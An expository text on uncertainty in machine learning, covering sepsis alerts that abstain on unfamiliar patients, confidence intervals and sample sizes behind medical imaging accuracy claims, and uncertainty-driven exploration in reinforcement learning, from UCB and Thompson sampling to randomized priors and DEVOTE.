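Most false alarms arise because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 35 of 1,000 patients develop it, and an alarm flags 60% of them and 6% of the others, which is roughly what happened at Emory. It raises 21 correct alerts and 58 false ones, so 27% of alerts are correct. Now suppose the alarm abstains on 8% of the septic patients and 20% of the others, and that these patients would have triggered alerts as often as the rest of their group. About 19 correct alerts and 46 false ones remain, so the correct share rises only to 29%. Abstention helps much more if the unfamiliar patients are the ones causing false alarms, for example because their data are missing or mistyped.

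Many false alarms come from patients who are familiar but ambiguous, so a test for unfamiliar patients will not remove them. About half of COMPOSER's false alarms in the 2021 study involved patients who had another serious problem, such as an infection without organ damage, or who developed sepsis after the 48-hour limit.

In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) use a language model for ambiguous cases, where COMPOSER's score is between 0.5 and 0.75. The model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, and a formula ranks the possible diagnoses. Staff get an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In a live test with the alerts hidden from staff, the share of correct alerts rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, with no loss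 of sensitivity. But for patients without sepsis, the team counted an alert as false only if sepsis ranked first, so staff would see more false alarms than the 58.2% implies.

Allowing the first Epic model to abstain also would not have fixed its dependence on doctors' suspicions. A patient whose doctor has just ordered a blood culture resembles thousands of earlier patients, so the model would have made a confident prediction that gave the doctor no new information.

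Abstention should help most when a model moves to a new hospital, where the patients are unfamiliar. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, tested this on past records with a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will die, using conformal prediction sets with a permitted error rate of 10%. At the Boston hospital that supplied the training data, the model left 29.4% of patients to a doctor and made errors on 10.5%. In a database covering many other hospitals, it left 38.6% to a doctor and made errors on 11.8%.

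The overall error rate thus stayed close to its target, but doctors had more work. Among patients for whom the model gave a single answer, however, the error rate rose from about 15% to 19%. Yang and colleagues report that the model without conformal prediction was wrong for 43.8% of the outside patients. This is a weak comparison, because predicting that everyone would survive would have been wrong for only 17%.

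Epic's second version includes a crude form of abstention. The company advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, so they had no reliable score beforehand. Disregarding unreliable scores is sensible, but staff still need to recognize sepsis in these patients without them.

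### What to do with an indeterminate patient

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. In the live system, nurses saw an alert only when a score passed the threshold, and Boussina and colleagues describe no separate message for indeterminate cases. Nurses would then see no alert both when COMPOSER predicted low risk and when it made no prediction.

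Sending a doctor to every indeterminate patient is impractical. About 3% of the patient-hours in the 2021 study were septic. If the model abstained on 8% of septic hours and 20% of the rest, a 20-bed unit would have about 94 indeterminate patient-hours a day, of which only about 1 in 80 would be septic. Between 0.4% and 1.2% of low-scoring hours were septic, so the average indeterminate patient is at only slightly higher risk than a low-scoring one. An alert for each indeterminate result would bring back most of the interruptions that COMPOSER was meant to remove.

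The developers suggest sorting indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and by the risk score the network would have given. If important measurements are missing, staff can order the tests, and COMPOSER can reassess the patient an hour later. If the record is complete but unusual, more data of the same kind may not help, and clinicians should assess these patients without the score, starting with those whose withheld score was high. In either case, the chart should show that there is no valid score, so that nobody takes a missing score as reassurance. A patient who remains indeterminate for several hours deserves a visit even without other warning signs.

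The developers also propose tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month. A sudden rise could mean a laboratory has changed its equipment or a different group of patients is arriving. The hospital could then check the model and retrain it if necessary. The San Diego team monitored input data and accuracy after the launch, but the main text of its outcome study does not report how often COMPOSER abstained in live use.

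## Accuracy claims for medical imaging models and the number of patients behind them

A hospital deciding whether a model is good enough to use often relies on a published figure, such as a sensitivity of 90%. Researchers measured that figure on a limited number of patients, and testing on other patients would have given a different one. A confidence interval shows how far the published figure may be from the one that unlimited testing on similar patients would give.

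However narrow it is, such an interval says nothing about how doubtful the network's reading of one patient's scan is.

### Fifty patients or five hundred

If a network detects tumours in 45 of 50 patients who have one, its observed sensitivity is 90%. The simplest 95% interval, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of patients, so the interval runs from 82% to 98%. This method is unreliable when p is near 100%. If the network had found all 50 tumours, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 50 patients are too few to show that the network never misses a tumour.

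The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true sensitivity instead of the observed one. It keeps every value that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed share. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the network detects tumours in 45 of 50 patients, the interval for its sensitivity is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or 79% to 96%. If it detects all 50, the interval is 93% to 100%. If it detects 450 of 500, the sensitivity is 90%, the same as for 45 of 50, but the interval is 87% to 92%, about a third as wide with ten times as many patients.

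Only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity. In the German breast screening study, radiologists found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, so a test set with 500 cancers would require more than 80,000 women.

### Whether a rival at 86% is worse

Suppose a second network has a sensitivity of 86%, finding 43 tumours in the same 50 patients where the first found 45. Even if the first network found every tumour that the second did, the approximate 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity would run from −1 to 9 percentage points, so 50 patients are too few to show which network is better.

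With 500 patients, the rival finds 430 tumours, and its Wilson interval of 83% to 89% overlaps with the first network's 87% to 92%. When both networks read the same scans, whether the difference could be chance depends on the scans where only one of them is right, though readers often judge it by the overlap. If b is the number of tumours that only the first network finds, c the number that only the rival finds, and n the number of patients, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The table compares two cases, and in both the first network finds 450 tumours and the rival finds 430.

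| | Networks miss mostly the same tumours | Networks never miss the same tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Found only by the first network | 25 | 70 |
| Found only by the rival | 5 | 50 |
| 95% interval for the difference (points) | 1.9 to 6.1 | −0.3 to 8.3 |

The rival is almost certainly worse in the first case, even though the intervals overlap, but it may be just as good in the second. Readers cannot tell which case applies from the two sensitivities and the number of patients alone.

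### What published papers report

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation, the outlining of an organ or tumour on a scan, from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. One paper gave confidence intervals for its model's performance, and 55% gave no measure of variation, although 83% claimed to outperform the best existing methods.

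The team then reconstructed the missing intervals. The usual score for an outline is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the network's outline shares with the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. An interval for the average Dice score requires the standard deviation of the scores across patients. Most papers omit it, so the team fitted a curve to results from an earlier competition to predict the standard deviation from the average. At an average of 0.90, the curve gives a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a test on 62 patients would have a 95% interval of about 0.88 to 0.92. The curve also worked well on data from 56 other competitions.

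For the 77 papers with enough information, the median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median lead of the best method over the runner-up was 0.01. In 65% of these papers, the runner-up's average lay inside the winner's interval. As with the two tumour detectors, this does not rule out that the winner was better, because the methods were tested on the same scans.

A second study, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), addressed that question directly. It added 126 classification papers from the same conference, for a total of 347. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether their results were statistically significant. For each paper with enough information, the team estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the top-ranked one.

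For classification, the calculation again uses the images that only one network got right. It starts from the assumption that all combinations of shared and separate errors are equally likely. If only the winner was right on b images and only the runner-up on c, the probability of a false claim equals the probability that a fair coin, tossed b + c + 1 times, lands heads at least b + 1 times. Suppose the winner has an accuracy of 95% on 500 images and the runner-up 94%, with 10 images that only the winner got right and 5 that only the runner-up got right. The probability of a false claim is then about 11%.

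| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 43 | 131 |
| Papers with more than a 5% chance of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% chance of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

These percentages are shares of papers, not of false claims. The 86% includes every paper whose chance of being wrong is above 5%, whether that chance is 6% or 45%. The 5% limit is also fairly lenient. The tumour detectors that never miss the same tumour would pass it, with about a 3.5% chance of being wrong, even though the 95% interval for their difference includes zero.

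The weakest part of the calculation is the agreement between networks, meaning how often two networks are both right, which papers rarely report. The team measured it on other tasks, where the median was 67% of images, and applied that value to the published papers. This value is impossible for accurate networks, since two with accuracies of 95% and 94% must both be right on at least 89% of images. In such cases the team used the nearest possible value, which implies that the two networks never get the same image wrong. Networks probably share many errors, because some images are hard for all of them, so the estimated chance of a false claim may be too high for accurate classifiers. In the example, that chance would be about 25% if the networks share no errors and 11% if they share most of them. Both are above 5%, and the main conclusion also held when the team assumed higher agreement.

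Other problems make the estimates too low. Researchers who try several versions of a model on the same test images and report the best one will overstate its lead. The calculation does not correct for this or for the tendency to publish only favourable comparisons.

The median test set had 500 images in classification papers and 62 in segmentation papers. In simulations, Christodoulou and colleagues found that confirming a lead of one percentage point in accuracy would take at least 4,000 images, eight times the classification median. Confirming a lead of 0.01 in Dice would take about 620. Segmentation needs fewer images because each outline contains thousands of pixels that can be right or wrong, whereas each classified image provides only one right or wrong result.

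### How many cases a reliable interval needs

Reporting a 95% confidence interval helps only if about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested common methods for computing intervals on 12 segmentation and 12 classification tasks, using results from 19 trained models for each group of tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results on each task and treated it as the truth, so they knew the model's true performance. They then sampled as many as 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from that distribution and counted how many of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

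The number of cases needed ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, the performance measure and the precision required. The table gives approximate numbers for a typical model and task, estimated with the bootstrap.

| Performance measure | Cases for at least 92.5% coverage | Cases for an interval 5 points wide |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 25 | 250 |
| AUC | 25 | More than 1,000 |
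| Balanced accuracy | 50 | 1,000 |
| Average distance between outlines | 75 | – |

The last measure needs more cases because its scores are skewed. The distance between two outlines has no upper limit, whereas a Dice score cannot fall below 0, so a few very inaccurate outlines can dominate the average distance. A small test set may contain none of them, which makes its interval too narrow and too optimistic. Differences in skewness accounted for about half of the variation in how quickly coverage approached 95%.

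The way researchers average results across diseases also affects how uncertain an accuracy figure is. Ordinary accuracy counts every patient equally. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares correct for each diagnosis, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Suppose a network is right for 95% of 450 patients with a common condition and 70% of 50 patients with a rare one. Its accuracy is 92.5%, give or take 2.3 points. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%, give or take 6.4 points. The margin is wider because the 50 patients with the rare condition determine half of the average.

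Across André and colleagues' tasks, the averaging method did not consistently affect the width of the intervals, but it did affect their coverage. Ordinary accuracy reached about 94% coverage with 50 cases, while balanced accuracy needed three times as many. Because ordinary accuracy can hide poor results on a rare disease, a team may still have good clinical reasons to choose balanced accuracy, but it should plan for a larger test set.

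### When the bootstrap is too narrow

Analysts can get an interval for a model's performance without retraining the network by bootstrapping the test patients instead of the training records. The percentile bootstrap uses the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies as the interval. It works for almost any performance measure and usually takes a few seconds.

The percentile bootstrap resamples the test set, so it cannot produce a kind of case that the set lacks. If a network is right on all 50 test patients, it is right on every resampled set, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as the Wald interval does. With 10 cases, the bootstrap's 95% intervals for accuracy typically had 91% coverage, compared with close to 95% for the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval's advantage became negligible above about 25 cases. Even with reliable coverage, tests of 10 cases were not useful, because their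 intervals were typically about 50 percentage points wide.

Unequal numbers of patients per diagnosis also cause problems in larger tests. With 50 cases, every severe failure of the percentile bootstrap for accuracy came from a test set with unequal groups. The choice of bootstrap can also matter. BCa, a corrected version that the widely used Python library SciPy applies by default, did well for averages but failed for medians, where its coverage fell as the test set grew. André and colleagues found the percentile version the most dependable overall.

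None of these methods works properly if the analyst treats several images of one patient as separate patients. Suppose a test uses 500 images, ten from each of 50 patients, and the network is either right on all ten of a patient's images or wrong on all ten. The test then gives no more information about accuracy than one image per patient would. At 90% accuracy, the correct interval is about 79% to 96%, but an analyst who counts images will report 87% to 92%. Resampling whole patients, with all their images, avoids the error.

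### What regulators and journals ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. It also recommends reporting results by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and by hospital and type of equipment.

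The draft says that conclusions from the estimate alone are generally not acceptable for the main analysis of a diagnostic device. A company can instead set a target in advance and show that the lower end of the interval exceeds it. With a target of 85%, a network that found 450 of 500 tumours would pass, and one that found 45 of 50 would fail. The draft also warns about software that rejects poor images before analysing them. If a network rejects 50 of 500 patients' images and is right on 428 of the other 450, its accuracy is 95% on the images it analysed, but 86% if all the rejected images are counted as errors. The FDA recommends reporting this worst case.

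The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, although André and colleagues write that the FDA "requires" confidence intervals. The agency has also been slow to complete it. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on a lower-priority list. In October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but no final version appears to have been published by early December. Two major trade associations had objected that the draft partly repeats existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*).

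Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and justify the number of patients. Because it is a reporting standard, journals can enforce it but regulators do not.

European law is less specific. The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers of diagnostic devices to state the limits of their accuracy. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Neither law explicitly requires a confidence interval, so a manufacturer could declare a sensitivity of 90% without one.

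### A different hospital

These intervals cover only sampling error. The interval of 87% to 92% applies to patients like those in the test, and sensitivity may be much lower at a hospital with different scanners or sicker patients, as tests of the retinal networks in India and of the biopsy system on a second scanner showed. The interval also applies to only one trained network. A claim that a training method is better must also account for differences between training runs, a common problem in reinforcement learning.

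Testing at several hospitals gives some information about how they differ. The FDA draft says that test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. But pooling the patients into one interval would hide the differences between hospitals. Suppose five hospitals each test a network on 100 patients with tumours, and it detects tumours in 94, 92, 90, 85 and 79 of those patients. The pooled sensitivity is 88%, with a Wilson interval of 85% to 91%, but two hospitals' results lie above that interval and one lies well below it.

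Predicting accuracy at a sixth hospital requires a prediction interval based on the variation between hospitals, not between patients. The standard deviation of the five hospitals' results is 6 percentage points. If hospitals' results follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital that tests 100 patients runs from about 70% up to 100%. Adding thousands of patients at the same five hospitals would make the pooled interval very narrow but would leave most of this uncertainty, because it comes from having seen only five hospitals. The prediction interval also assumes that the sixth hospital resembles the other five.

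The ordinary interval is still worth reporting because it usually sets a minimum for the uncertainty. If a company cannot show that its network exceeds 85% sensitivity on patients like those it tested, it has even less basis for claiming so elsewhere. A hospital that wants to know how well the network works on its own patients can test it on them before relying on it. Testing fifty local patients with tumours would give an interval as wide as 79% to 96%, but that interval would apply to the hospital's own patients.

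## Exploration when reward is many steps away

The networks in the medical cases learned from data that people had already collected. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data and only finds out whether an action is good by trying it, so its uncertainty can also guide what it learns next.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game called DeepSea, played on an N-by-N grid. The agent starts each episode, or attempt, in the top left corner. At every step it drops one row and moves left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. Each move right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry none. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The agent reaches the chest only by moving right every time. It has two actions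 to choose from, and the one that moves it right varies from cell to cell.

With 50 rows, an agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest on average once in 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) episodes, which would take about 36 years at a million episodes a second. An agent that always follows its best guess never reaches the chest, because each move right carries a small penalty and the chest is as likely to hold a bomb as treasure.

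An agent that tracks its uncertainty needs about 26 episodes on average, and about 50 at worst, to reach the chest. Until it has opened the chest, it acts as if the treasure were there. It moves right wherever it has learned which button does that, and guesses when it reaches a diagonal cell for the first time. A wrong guess takes it off the diagonal, so it can't reach the chest in that episode, but it learns which button to press in that cell next time. Each episode therefore teaches it the correct button for at least one more of the 50 cells.

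A similar counting argument works for other problems with a limited number of situations. When an optimistic agent earns less than it predicted, it must have taken some action whose result it was still uncertain about, and this can happen only a limited number of times for each action. On the 50-row grid, the agent can reach 1,275 cells, with two actions in each. Even if every episode tested just one new action, 2,550 episodes would test them all. That number grows with the square of the number of rows, whereas the number needed for random play doubles with every extra row.

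### Upper confidence bounds and regret

The theory starts with a simpler problem called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, in which each choice pays out at once and does not affect later choices. Suppose a clinic has two treatments for a minor complaint and expects to see T patients. A rule called UCB1, described in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), tries each treatment once and then always chooses the one with the highest upper confidence bound:

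UCB(a) = average result of a + √(2 ln T / n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of patients who have received treatment a, and every result lies between 0 and 1. The second term is half the width of a very cautious confidence interval. For a fixed number of patients, the true average lies outside the interval with a probability of at most 2/T⁴. With T = 1,000, the clinic might be in this position after 500 patients:

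| Treatment | Patients | Success rate | Half-width (points) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 60% | 19 | 79% |
| B | 100 | 50% | 37 | 87% |

The rule chooses B, even though B has done worse so far, because results from 100 patients don't rule out that B is much better than it looks. If B keeps succeeding half the time, its upper bound falls below 79% after about 70 more patients, and the rule returns to A.

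Regret measures what such experiments cost. It is the expected total from always choosing the best option, minus the expected total from the options actually chosen:

regret = μ*T − Σ μ(aₜ)

where μ(a) is the true average result of option a and μ* is the highest of these averages. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, each patient who gets B adds 0.1 to the regret.

A simpler rule would give 90% of patients the treatment that looks best and choose at random for the rest. Over 1,000 patients, UCB1 would give B to roughly 250, for a regret of 25. The simpler rule would give it to about 50, for a regret of 5, ignoring early mistakes. Over a million patients, UCB1 would give B to about 2,500, for a regret of 250, and the simpler rule would give it to about 50,000, for a regret of 5,000. UCB1's wide intervals therefore lead to lower regret than the simpler rule only in the long run. For K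 options and T patients, the textbook proves that choosing by such intervals can keep regret to the order of √(KT log T), so the average regret per patient shrinks towards zero as T grows.

### From averages to neural networks

UCB1 keeps a separate average for each option, which doesn't help when every patient is different. LinUCB, introduced in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), assumes that the expected result is a weighted sum of the case's features x, such as age and blood pressure. With fitted weights θ, its upper bound is

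xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where A = I + Σ xxᵀ

The sum runs over past cases, I is the identity matrix and α sets the width. The bonus is small for combinations of features that past cases covered well. Suppose the clinic has given a treatment to 99 patients with features (1, 0) and 3 with features (0, 1). A then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, so the bonus is 0.1α for another patient with features (1, 0) and 0.5α for another with features (0, 1). For a patient with features (0.6, 0.8), a combination the clinic has never seen, the bonus is 0.40α.

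Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, extended this to neural networks. Their method, NeuralUCB, replaces the features in the bonus with the gradient g, a list of how much the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly:

f(x) + γ√(gᵀZ⁻¹g / m)

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, γ scales the bonus, m is the number of units in each layer, and Z accumulates past gradients as A accumulates past features. If a new case has a gradient like those of many past cases, training has already determined the weights that matter for it, and the bonus is small.

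Zhou and colleagues proved that the regret grows roughly as d√T, where d is an "effective dimension" that reflects how varied the gradients are. The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks. In a wide enough layer, each weight barely moves during training, so the gradients stay almost constant and the network behaves like a linear model with those gradients as its features.

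"Wide enough" means a width that grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is 10²⁸ units per layer, ignoring constants. Zhou and colleagues used 20 or 100 units and chose γ by trial. They noted that the required width is probably much larger than necessary. NeuralUCB had lower regret than the same network with random exploration, but the theorem doesn't explain this result because it doesn't apply to networks this narrow.

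The bound can also be uninformative. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, constructed cases in which it grows in proportion to T, a bound that any rule would meet. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) avoids this growth for ensembles of networks by assuming a fixed list of options.

Deb and colleagues' own methods choose options at random, without confidence intervals, and are less likely to choose an option the further its predicted result is from the best one. Their regret bounds still assume wide networks but do not depend on d, and in their experiments the methods consistently beat the earlier neural ones. When the reward is immediate, good predictions and well-chosen randomness may therefore be enough.

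### Uncertainty about distant rewards

DeepSea is harder because an exploration bonus for the next step alone fails. Once the agent knows which button moves right in the first cell, it learns nothing new there by pressing it, and doing so reduces its reward by 0.0002. An agent that looks only one step ahead will therefore always move left. The agent's uncertainty about the chest has to affect its choice in the first cell, 49 moves earlier.

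Value functions can carry it back, because they satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + max Q(s′, a′)]

The value of action a in situation s is the immediate reward r plus the value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. While the chest is closed, the value of moving right in the last cell has an upper end just under 1. This upper end falls by 0.0002 with each earlier cell, to 0.99 in the first. Moving left there is worth 0, so an optimistic agent moves right.

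*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) derives a similar equation for variance, in which the uncertainty at one step includes the uncertainty at the next. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) shows that earlier such equations gave only an upper bound on the variance, because they ignored the part that comes from chance in the environment. Its corrected equation keeps only the epistemic part, the part that exploration can reduce.

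The variances of independent uncertainties add up, but their standard deviations do not. If each of 50 steps has an independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.7. An agent that adds a bonus of 0.1 to the reward at every step ends up with a total bonus of 5 and will explore far too much.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws a value for every option from the current probability distribution before each choice and picks the option with the highest draw, so it needs no explicit bound. In the clinic's situation above, starting from a flat prior, it would choose B for about 3.5% of patients, whereas UCB1 would certainly choose B. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) adapts the method to neural networks using the same wide-network theory as NeuralUCB, and Deb and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

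In a problem with many steps, the agent has to sample a whole value function and keep it for the entire episode. In DeepSea, half of the sampled value functions will predict treasure in the chest, and in those episodes the agent heads right all the way. If it sampled again at every step, it would keep changing direction and its play would be close to random. The table shows how the number of episodes grows with N, according to Osband and colleagues.

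| How the agent explores | Episodes needed in DeepSea |
|---|---|
| Always follows its best guess | Never learns |
| Best guess with some random actions | Grows as 2ᴺ |
| Bonus for what the next step will teach | Never learns |
| Optimism about the whole episode | Grows as N |
| Thompson sampling once per episode | Grows as N |

Random draws can also produce optimism. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) adds random noise to the training targets several times and uses the highest resulting value. This did about as well as an explicit bonus on a 10-row DeepSea. That test is easy, though, because random play succeeds once in 1,024 episodes.

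### Networks that disagree where they lack data

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games, outputs a value for each action. In training, it moves the value of the action it took towards the reward plus its highest value for the next step. It explores by occasionally taking a random action.

Bootstrapped DQN (2016) approximates Thompson sampling with an ensemble of networks. Each network trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random and uses that network's value estimates to choose actions until the episode ends.

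Each network has to learn from its own predictions for the next step. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove that a common way of training on uncertain targets passes back their average but not their spread. If half of the networks expected treasure in the chest and half expected a bomb, and all trained on the average, every network would value the chest at 0 and the agent would never go there.

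Bootstrapped DQN has another weakness. Before the agent has found any reward, all its networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places it has never visited. They then agree, and the agent has no reason to go anywhere new. The 2018 paper fixes this by adding to each trainable network fₖ a second network pₖ with fixed random weights, called a randomized prior function:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a)

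Training adjusts fₖ until the sum fₖ + pₖ fits the data. In familiar situations, fₖ corrects for whatever pₖ adds, so the networks agree. In new situations, fₖ hasn't been trained to make that correction, so their predictions differ, and at least one network will usually predict a value high enough to justify a visit.

Osband and colleagues tested this on a version of DeepSea with up to 60 rows, using ensembles of 20 networks and five training runs. With the priors, the number of episodes needed to solve a grid with N rows grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without priors beat random exploration but failed on large grids. Methods that added bonuses for uncertainty scaled much worse than ensembles with priors, even with exact counts of the agent's visits.

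Monte Carlo dropout, the method that helped rank retinal photographs, also did badly. The paper proves that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the spread of the method's predictions unchanged, so an agent that relies on that spread is no less uncertain after a thousand visits than after one.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures novelty without an ensemble. One network has fixed random weights, and a second trains to reproduce its output in the situations the agent visits. The second network's error is small in familiar situations and large in new ones. RND adds this error to the reward as a bonus, and ordinary value learning carries the bonus back to earlier steps.

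In 2023, Osband and colleagues described epistemic neural networks, which generalise ensembles. These networks take a random index z as an extra input, and each z gives a different plausible answer. In an ordinary ensemble, z selects one of the networks. A small addition to a single large network can serve the same purpose with much less computation than an ensemble.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration. The player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, and later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In 2015, DQN scored 0 on this game, although it matched or beat a professional tester on many other Atari games.

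Osband and colleagues reported in 2018 that randomized priors made a large difference in this game, but they tested only three runs per setting. RND averaged 8,152 points the same year, above the human average of 4,753. The same learning algorithm without the bonus reached 2,497, so some of the improvement over DQN came from the algorithm and the amount of training. RND trained on nearly 2 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play.

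Like UCB1's bonus, RND's bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, but it is not a confidence bound, because nothing ensures that the true value lies below the estimate plus the bonus. That shrinkage may matter more than correct coverage when the agent is choosing where to go next, much as a retinal network only had to rank its photographs by uncertainty to refer the right ones.

### Three ways that value uncertainty fails

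Methods that estimate the uncertainty of values directly have worked in some tasks and failed in others. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of these failures and built DEVOTE, a method to fix three of them.

One cause is that uncertainty estimates become too low away from the data. When the team trained networks on a few clusters of points, ordinary ensembles and networks with random priors became confident in the gaps between clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The usual random priors were almost straight lines over the range of the data. A straight line fixed at two points is also fixed between them, so the predictions could hardly vary in the gaps.

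DEVOTE's priors are instead sums of many cosine waves with random frequencies, and a length scale ℓ sets how quickly they vary. A prior's values at two points have a correlation of about 0.61 when the points are one length scale apart, and about 0.01 when they are three apart. On eight public datasets with a gap cut out of the middle, uncertainty from these priors was higher at a badly predicted point in the gap than at a familiar point 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the usual priors and 73% for an ordinary ensemble. But the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty correlated better with the size of the errors (0.30 against 0.18), so the new priors were more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for estimating how wrong a prediction was.

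A second cause is that the priors distort the reward signal. Each value includes a prior, so when a network learns from its own next-step values, its trainable part has to fit the reward plus the change in the prior from one step to the next. If the reward is 0 and the prior goes from 0.3 to −0.4, the trainable part learns as if the agent had just received a reward of −0.7 (ignoring any discount on later rewards). The error then spreads to earlier steps.

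DEVOTE divides the work between separate networks:

1. A base network b learns values from the real rewards alone.
2. A corrector c learns to cancel the prior g in the situations the agent has visited. The remainder, |g + c|, is near zero there and larger elsewhere.
3. A third network, u, learns the total remainder that the agent can expect to meet later if it goes on exploring.

The agent explores by choosing actions with a high value of

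b + β × average of (|g + c| + u)

where the average is over several random priors and β sets the weight on exploration. A separate policy learns to maximise b alone. The team found that taking the absolute value of the remainder worked better than keeping its sign, since positive and negative remainders can no longer cancel out.

The third cause is that the networks stop adapting. As the agent explores, different parts of the environment become the novel ones, so the target of exploration keeps changing. Networks that train for a long time on changing targets can lose the ability to learn, and more and more of their units become inactive. DEVOTE counters this with soft resets. At fixed intervals, usually every 250,000 steps, it moves the weights of the exploration networks halfway towards new random values, but it does not reset the base network. In a U-shaped maze, an agent without resets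 stayed in the part it already knew, while one with resets went on into the other corridor.

### How DEVOTE compared with other methods

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with SAC, a standard algorithm that explores only through random variation in its actions. They also compared it with RND, Thompson sampling with randomized priors, and SOMBRL, which seeks out situations where a learned model of the environment is uncertain. The first three tasks in the table had no reward, so the team measured how much of the environment each agent visited.

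| Task | Steps | DEVOTE's result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea with 50 rows | 500,000 | Equal to the best alternative |
| Spiral maze | 5 million | Best |
| Simulated running robot | 5 million | Best |
| Four-legged robot in a maze with a wall | 40 million | Best |
| Robot arm moving a cube to a target | 40 million | Best |

In the last two tasks, a simple reward led the agent into a dead end. The four-legged robot earned points for moving towards its goal, but a wall blocked the direct route, so it had to give up some of those points to go round. DEVOTE reached the goal sooner than the alternatives in both tasks.

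The alternatives performed inconsistently across tasks. RND improved on SAC in DeepSea but failed in the spiral maze. Thompson sampling did well in the spiral maze but hardly helped in the other two reward-free tasks. Its poor result in DeepSea does not contradict the 2018 experiments, because the agents had only 10,000 episodes. Growth as N³ in the episodes needed for N rows suggests that 50 rows could take roughly 125,000.

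The comparison probably favors DEVOTE somewhat. The team chose DEVOTE's length scale separately for each task, from four candidates, according to how well the agent explored, and this choice made a large difference in the spiral maze and the running task. They also changed SOMBRL to fit their set-up, and all the tasks gave the agent exact positions and speeds instead of camera images.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove no guarantees about calibration or how fast DEVOTE explores. Their bonus adds up absolute remainders, so it is not the upper end of an interval with known coverage. A robot maker could use it to decide where a robot should gather data, but not to claim that an untried action is safe.

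### How few runs these comparisons use

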